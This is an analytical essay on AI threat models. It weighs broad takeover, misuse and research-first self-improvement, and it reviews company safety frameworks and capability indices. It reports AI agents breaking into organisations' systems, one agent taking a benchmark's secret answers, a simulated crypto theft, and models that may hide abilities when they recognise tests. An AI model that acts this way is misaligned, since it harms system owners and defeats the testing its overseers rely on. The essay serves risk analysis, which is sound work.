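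Still, the models' advantage over experts on written questions translated into at most a modest advantage for novices who had to do the work. A protocol gives the steps but doesn't teach someone who has never seen healthy cells to recognize them, and a failed attempt can waste days. Lee's example of Edison testing filaments fits this case well. It would fit less well if an experienced biologist used the model or if the model could send instructions to an automated laboratory, but the trial didn't test either condition.

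### Money and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest recent case that people who worry about AI should think about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, but technology has made people vastly more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can increase human power again, as long as people keep control of what it can access.

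Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to be slow. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people and organizations to use those products well. The last stage depends on habits, training, law and trust, so better models do not automatically speed it up. Their main historical example is the electric motor. Factory owners who replaced one big steam engine with one big motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

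"AI as Normal Technology" predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The persuasion trials have not refuted the second part, because changing an opinion on a policy or giving a few pence to charity hardly goes against anyone's interests. But AI has now clearly beaten trained people at ordinary persuasion, so the prediction looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

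Economic data support their view so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Even the 0.3 percent comes from people building and equipping data centres in the hope of future profits, not from wealth that AI produced by thinking. In the same autumn, AI models were proving conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

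However, GDP would miss a small firm that had become very powerful, and it reflects what companies did with the models of the previous year or two. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that AI was already spreading much faster than earlier technologies, partly because professionals use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganize. Unlike a motor, which could not help a factory owner redesign the factory, a capable model could also help with its own adoption.

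The strongest reply is that some kinds of power do not depend on adoption. An agent got into Hugging Face's systems without the company having to reorganize its business or trust an AI with anything. An AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for customers or regulators. In a simulation that Cheng and colleagues ran at Anthropic, Mythos Preview stole $35 million by exploiting flaws in programs that hold and pay out cryptocurrency, while the next-best model stole about $20 million. A real thief would also have to keep the money and turn it into something useful, and exchanges and police would try to prevent that. The reply therefore shows that slow adoption in hospitals and banks is poor evidence about how quickly a model could break into them, but it does not show that AI will become powerful quickly.

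Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders adopt AI too, and that earlier tools for finding bugs automatically ended up helping defenders. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start. But while Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption to limit the harm AI can do, here it helps attackers, because organizations that are slow to install updates take longer to defend.

### What speeds up or holds back each route

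| Route | Time to learn whether an attempt worked | Whose cooperation it needs | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computers | Minutes to hours | Nobody's, if the target is weak | Active defenders and repaired flaws |
| Finding weaknesses in encryption | Hours for a complete attack, longer for a partial one | Nobody's, apart from whoever supplies the computers | Turning a discovery into a practical attack |
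| Persuasion by text | Minutes, but months for lasting change | The listener's | Attention, access and fading effects |
| AI research | Hours to weeks | The owner of the chips | Computation |
| Laboratory biology | Days to weeks | Suppliers and people with practical skill | Physical trials |
| Business and government | Months to years | Employers, customers and regulators | Trust and reorganization |

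Ability becomes power most readily where attempts take few resources, results are clear and success doesn't depend on other people's agreement. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) gives an example from cryptography. The attack on HAWK runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the system, so anyone can check it by running the code. The result on AES only speeds up an attack, and checking it takes much more human attention. Even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

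Secrecy holds a model back less in security and cryptography than Lee's argument would suggest, because much important software and nearly all standard cryptography are public. Where knowledge is private, a model that is skilled at breaking into computers can sometimes get it, as OpenAI's agent did when it took the secret answers to ExploitGym. But a model can't get knowledge this way if nobody has recorded it, such as the feel for healthy cells that a biologist learns by practice.

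People often give AI agents permission to act, so needing permission limits the agents less than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their agents computers and told them to attack, and businesses give agents access to their files and accounts because that makes them more useful. Trust takes longer to earn, and employers have good reason to withhold it while models perform unevenly. As models become more reliable, employers will have less reason to withhold trust, and people will hand over control that no model could have taken by force.

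## What the evidence implies for threat models

An AI system that lacks an ability can still do great harm if a person, a tool or another system supplies that ability. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, with which abilities and through which steps. The three threat models that dominate the debate differ mainly in where the missing abilities come from.

In a broad takeover, one system excels at everything that matters and seizes control. In misuse, a person with harmful aims uses a system that has one dangerous skill. In a research-first threat, a system strong at AI research produces the abilities it lacks by improving itself or building successors. Bostrom's scenario starts with research and ends in a broad takeover.

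| Threat model | What the system must be good at | Source of everything else | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad takeover | Every essential ability | None | One weakness that the system cannot work around |
| Misuse | One dangerous skill | A person | A gap that neither the person nor the system can fill |
| Research first | AI research | Later systems | Slow or narrow gains, or owners who withhold computers |

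If the critics of 2015 were entirely right that skill in one domain never became ability in another, a broad takeover would be impossible until developers had built every essential ability separately. The research-first route would not work, because better AI research would not lead to better hacking or persuasion. Misuse would be just as dangerous, since it requires only one skill.

### Armstrong's model of a lopsided intelligence

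In 2014 Stuart Armstrong added a small numerical model to *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. Each system gets separate scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific ability, and its power is the product of the three. A score near zero therefore keeps power low even when the other two are high. Armstrong chose a product because a commenter's argument from evolution implied that a being very weak in one ability would lose to a more general one.

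Armstrong assumed that the first three profiles below take equal effort to build. The last column uses a stricter rule than his, under which a system is only as powerful as its weakest ability.

| Profile (social, spatial, scientific) | Product | Weakest ability |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced system (10, 10, 10) | 1,000 | 10 |
| Uneven system (20, 20, 5) | 2,000 | 5 |
| Social specialist (100, 5, 5) | 2,500 | 5 |
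| Two specialists, joined perfectly (100, 100, 5) | 50,000 | 5 |
| Two specialists, joined badly (21, 21, 5) | 2,205 | 5 |
| Social specialist with a person who raises both weak scores to 50 (100, 50, 50) | 250,000 | 50 |

If power is the product of a system's abilities, a developer should build the specialist. The balanced system is more powerful if power depends only on the weakest ability. The specialist also loses under milder rules such as the harmonic mean, which penalizes a low score more than a product does but still gives some credit for high ones. Under the harmonic mean, the first three profiles score 10, 10 and 7.3.

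The assumption of equal effort matters as much as the rule. Armstrong suggested that strong social skills might be fairly easy to build but depend on a delicate balance that spatial training would upset, or that self-improvement might be easier in narrow domains. The small agents that got worse at shopping after training on household chores fit the first suggestion. The largest models fit it less well, because their developers have improved many abilities at once.

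Two specialists are twenty times as powerful as one if joined perfectly, but weaker than one if joined badly. Armstrong thought the bad case might be realistic, since nobody knew how a program with social skills should exchange information with one that predicts the stock market. *When Skills Fail to Compose* found good results when a model applied two skills in turn and bad results when it applied them at once.

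The person in the last row makes the biggest difference, multiplying the specialist's power by a hundred. But a person who scores 50 in every ability has a power of 125,000 alone, so the specialist only doubles it under the product rule, and adds nothing if the weakest ability determines power. If the person scores 50 in two abilities but only 5 in the social one, the specialist makes them twenty times as powerful under the product rule and ten times as powerful under the weakest-ability rule. So a narrow system is most dangerous when its one skill is the ability that most limits the people using it.

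This explains why the evidence on misuse differs so much between fields. In the laboratory trial, novices lacked the manual skill and trained eye that come from practice, which a language model could not give them. Someone who wants to break into a weakly defended network mostly lacks the skill to find and exploit flaws, and the best models now have that skill.

Several people who replied to Armstrong thought his worry about generality missed the nearer danger. One wrote that an intelligence only has to be smart in a single dangerous domain, and that even a tool for designing weapons or viruses would eventually fall into the wrong hands. Another pointed out that anyone who uses a purely narrow system supplies the small amount of general intelligence in Armstrong's model. Armstrong answered that a narrow system can try only one approach, which has to work, while a general one can search through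 many. He still considered general systems the most worrying kind, but allowed that the most dangerous AI might combine minimal generality with an overwhelming advantage in one ability. A further reply raised a small-scale version of the research-first threat by asking about a system that specializes in making other specialists.

### The bullseye argument

Some critics of the takeover scenario expect developers to build an AI system that does not want to dominate humanity long before they build one that could. They argue that conquest demands near-best performance in strategy, persuasion, security, engineering, research and management all at once.

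They give several reasons why the second target is small. All people and all complex programs have flaws, and developers mostly fix the flaws that affect a system's intended job rather than those that would hinder conquest. A team of specialists usually beats one generalist, just as a relay team of a swimmer, a cyclist and a runner would beat a triathlon champion. Any plan would include steps the system could not calculate in advance, so it would need to run experiments, which would take time and might attract attention. A system that attacked too early would fail and put everyone on guard.

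The argument is strongest if the abilities are independent. Suppose a takeover requires a system to be in the top 1 percent in each of eight abilities. The chance that a randomly chosen system qualifies depends heavily on how strongly the abilities correlate. The figures below assume that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of abilities has the same correlation.

| Correlation between abilities | Chance of being in the top 1 percent at all eight |
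|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 0.5 (about the level for people's test scores) | About 1 in 55,000 |
| 0.73 (the typical level between benchmarks for AI models) | About 1 in 2,800 |

The kind of correlation behind the general factor therefore removes most of the apparent improbability. Even the last figure treats an AI system as a random draw, but developers try to improve every ability they can sell, and businesses will pay for strategy, persuasion, security and management. A company that trains an AI to run a large organization is also training it in much of what a takeover would require, whether or not the company intends to.

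But the correlations only compare models with one another, so all models could still lack something essential, as their failures on most freelance projects show. The reply to the bullseye argument therefore establishes that one system may lead in most of the relevant abilities, but not that its weakest ability will be good enough.

Research on human expertise complicates the standard of near-best performance. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes expertise as a store of mental representations specific to one domain. An experienced firefighter, for example, recognizes a type of fire and immediately knows what to expect and what to do. People build these representations through practice with good feedback, and where feedback is poor, even long experience may hardly help. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison that lists chess masters, physicists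 and test pilots among the professions that perform well, and intelligence analysts, stockbrokers and personnel selectors among those that perform badly.

Several of the abilities an AI would need for a takeover look more like an intelligence analyst's than a chess master's. An AI would have trouble learning them for the same reason people do. But the people defending against it would be no better at them, and in those fields an AI would need relatively little skill to perform nearly as well as the best humans.

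The part of the bullseye argument that holds up best is its attention to opponents. A system has to outdo unaided people and also other AI systems, some of which would be working for the defenders. Opponents can also look for its weak points, as the attackers of KataGo did, so a system that is superhuman on average can still lose to someone who steers it into situations it handles badly.

The prediction about early failures has had a small test. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organizations' systems. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures. The warning changed a company's official assessment but did not stop development, and Anthropic had released stronger models by November. Warnings will keep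 humanity ahead only if defences improve faster than AI systems do.

### Overlapping skills

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI take the opposite side in *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence consists of many skills but think those skills overlap substantially. In their example, nobody can say which of two siblings is smarter if one composes better music and the other writes better novels, but the comparison is easy if one is better at a single thing and the other at two thousand. They argue that to forecast AI's practical effects, it is enough to observe that AI is getting better at an ever wider range of skills and will eventually surpass people at skills of immense practical importance, even without an exact scale of intelligence.

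This avoids Davis's complaint about treating intelligence as one quantity. Their conclusion also depends little on whether skills really overlap or developers pay to improve each one separately. The range of skills widens either way, and the record since 2015 firmly supports that claim.

However, the number of skills an AI system has is a weak guide to its power, because even an advantage in two thousand skills isn't decisive if the system lacks another that is essential. If a system's weakest ability limits its power, one that has a thousand superb skills but can't repair a power station depends on whoever can. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore also assume that the system could get the missing skill from outside or find a plan that doesn't need it. This is plausible for many missing skills, since the system could use persuasion, money or tools to make up for them, but nobody has tested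 it for the physical work needed to keep a system running without human help.

The reason for the overlap also affects how much warning people would get. If developers have to train each skill separately, they should usually know which ones they have added. If skills come as by-products, a dangerous one could appear before anyone has looked for it. Anthropic gives an example of a by-product in its system card for Claude Opus 5, where it says that it did not train the model specifically for cyber tasks and that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains".

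A broad takeover by one current system therefore looks unlikely, because such systems still have too many gaps in their abilities. This is only partly reassuring under the research-first threat model, in which today's system only has to help build a better one.

### Separate thresholds in company frameworks and laws

AI companies have mostly organized their safety rules around particular dangers. These rules set thresholds, each describing an ability that would call for stronger precautions. The table compares the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* and the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

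| Danger | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons; at a higher level, replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | Gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Gives enough help with major attacks to cause severe additional harm |
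| Manipulation | No threshold | Can substantially and systematically change beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high (exploratory) |
| Misaligned AI | Has wide access, people's reliance and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge | Knows enough about its situation, and is stealthy enough, that it might seriously undermine human control |
| AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at comparable cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; at a higher level, can fully automate any team working on AI capabilities |

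Google derives its main thresholds by identifying the foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimal set of abilities a model would need for each. This is a sensible way to handle uneven abilities, because a model can reach a threshold even if it does badly at everything else.

The weapons thresholds also assume that people will supply abilities the model lacks. Anthropic's lower level concerns what someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree could do with the model. Its higher level concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. In Armstrong's terms, both levels measure the combined power of the people and the model, and the higher one depends on whether the model supplies the ability that was limiting the team.

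Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on a model's access to sensitive systems and how much people rely on it. Both come from the model's users, and neither is something a model can learn. A model could therefore reach the threshold without any new skill, just because a company connected it to more of the company's computers.

The absence of a cyber threshold from Anthropic's list is harder to justify. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls it odd to leave cyber risks out of the core threat models, but acknowledges the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough. The better reason to include them is that hacking can be turned into other resources more easily than most skills can. It can yield money, private knowledge, computing power or a copy of another company's model, any of which could supply what another plan lacks.

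GovAI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The laws start with a general measure, training compute, though, and then turn to particular dangers. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines by outcomes such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control.

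Training computation is a convenient trigger for regulation because regulators can estimate it before anyone has tested a model. It is a crude measure of ability, though, since better data can give a smaller model the same skills as a larger one. The European Commission may also consider benchmark results when it decides whether a model below the computation threshold poses systemic risk.

### A general score as a trigger

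Anthropic and Google both single out AI research in their frameworks because it could supply every other dangerous ability. Anthropic writes that it could make all the other listed threats develop "very quickly". Google warns that someone with enough computing power and a model that automates research might soon have abilities far beyond the framework's other thresholds.

This is also where a general capability score matters most. One of Anthropic's two tests for the research threshold is whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace at which AI's aggregate capabilities improve. The baseline is the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed much to research. For example, if a normal year brought three times as much computation and three times the efficiency, the effective scale of training would grow ninefold. A year at double the pace would bring two years' growth,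 or 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic (2026) clarified the definition in April because readers could have taken it to mean that researchers had become twice as productive, which would not necessarily double the pace of progress.

Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to track the pace of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted one straight line to the index before a chosen model and another after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the model chosen, so the same data could put the change in pace just below a doubling or far above one.

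A steeper trend line also does not show that AI caused the change. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, more than twice the 6 points a year for models without reasoning. That faster rise came with a new way of building models. Anthropic therefore also requires that automated research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

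In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on extensive confidential data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its main estimates. Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But METR also says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached these conclusions.

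Whether the company had crossed its own threshold depended on very small differences. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that the threshold had been crossed by November.

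On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other a trend. He also gives the best reason for counting a forecast, which is that benchmarks are lagging indicators. By the time they show faster progress, the research that produced it is already over.

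These findings are the most direct evidence yet for the research-first threat model. Bensinger asked in 2015 whether gains in the ability that drives self-improvement would spread to other abilities. METR's estimate concerns an index that combines many kinds of task, so the gains do spread at least in part. But the index covers little physical work, and a faster rise in it does not mean that laboratory skill or public trust is growing as fast. Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but this depends on the acceleration compounding.

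Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Under the current version, Anthropic promises measures such as keeping comprehensive records of critical AI development and using AI systems to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic separates these plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

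### What a weak result can rule out

A weak result is reassuring when a threat requires the ability being tested and nothing else could supply it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses this reasoning to argue that misaligned models pose little danger. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to act against their developer without detection. If that is true, the models could not carry out plans that depend on secrecy, however good they are at mathematics.

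According to the report, the claim might fail if models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, if relevant abilities change suddenly with scale, or if models recognize tests more often than the company realizes. A model that recognizes a test could hide what it can do. Anthropic had already acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out its earlier threshold for AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

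A model's weakness at a task is almost no evidence about whether it poses a threat that doesn't require that task. A model that cannot run a shop may still be able to break into the shop's computers. AI models quite often make childish mistakes in one job and perform at a world expert's level in another. People seldom do, so ordinary experience is misleading here.

Even a weakness at something essential may be temporary. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from middling to nearly perfect when it was run with software that had a better memory. Testers therefore need to give a model the tools and help that an attacker would give it. Google says it tries to do this, since others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google's own testers do. When the threat is misuse, the help should include a person, because a model tested alone may fail at a step that any user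 could complete.

### What a general score can warn of

A general score is much more useful for flagging possible danger than for ruling it out. Google uses general benchmarks, among other evidence, to decide whether a new model version has changed enough to need a fresh assessment. The strong correlations between abilities justify this, as does Opus 5, whose cyber skill probably came with its general improvement. If the general score jumps, testers have good reason to retest every dangerous ability, including those that nobody tried to teach.

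A moderate score provides much less assurance. Suppose a model is exactly average on a general index, and a tester wants to know the chance that it is more than one standard deviation above the average model at one dangerous task. Without the general score, the chance would be 16 percent. If the task correlates with the index at 0.90, the median for Epoch AI's benchmarks, the chance falls to about 1 percent. At 0.46, the lowest correlation Epoch AI found, it is still about 13 percent. These figures again assume bell curves. If nobody has measured a dangerous ability across many models, the tester does not know which correlation applies.

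Specialized training makes the problem worse, because a developer can raise one ability without changing the index much. A narrow biology model could be dangerous despite a very low index score, and only a direct test of the dangerous ability would reveal this.

Safeguards can be as specific as the tests when the danger has clear boundaries. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's blocks on biology questions by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A similar filter would not help much against a research-first threat, because AI research is the work Anthropic most wants its models to do, and dangerous AI research looks just like the useful kind.

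Emergent misalignment can spread from one kind of task to many others, so deception in a programming test is a reason to distrust the same model in medicine or finance. Tests of skill need a different rule, because doing badly at programming is no reason to trust the model in those fields.
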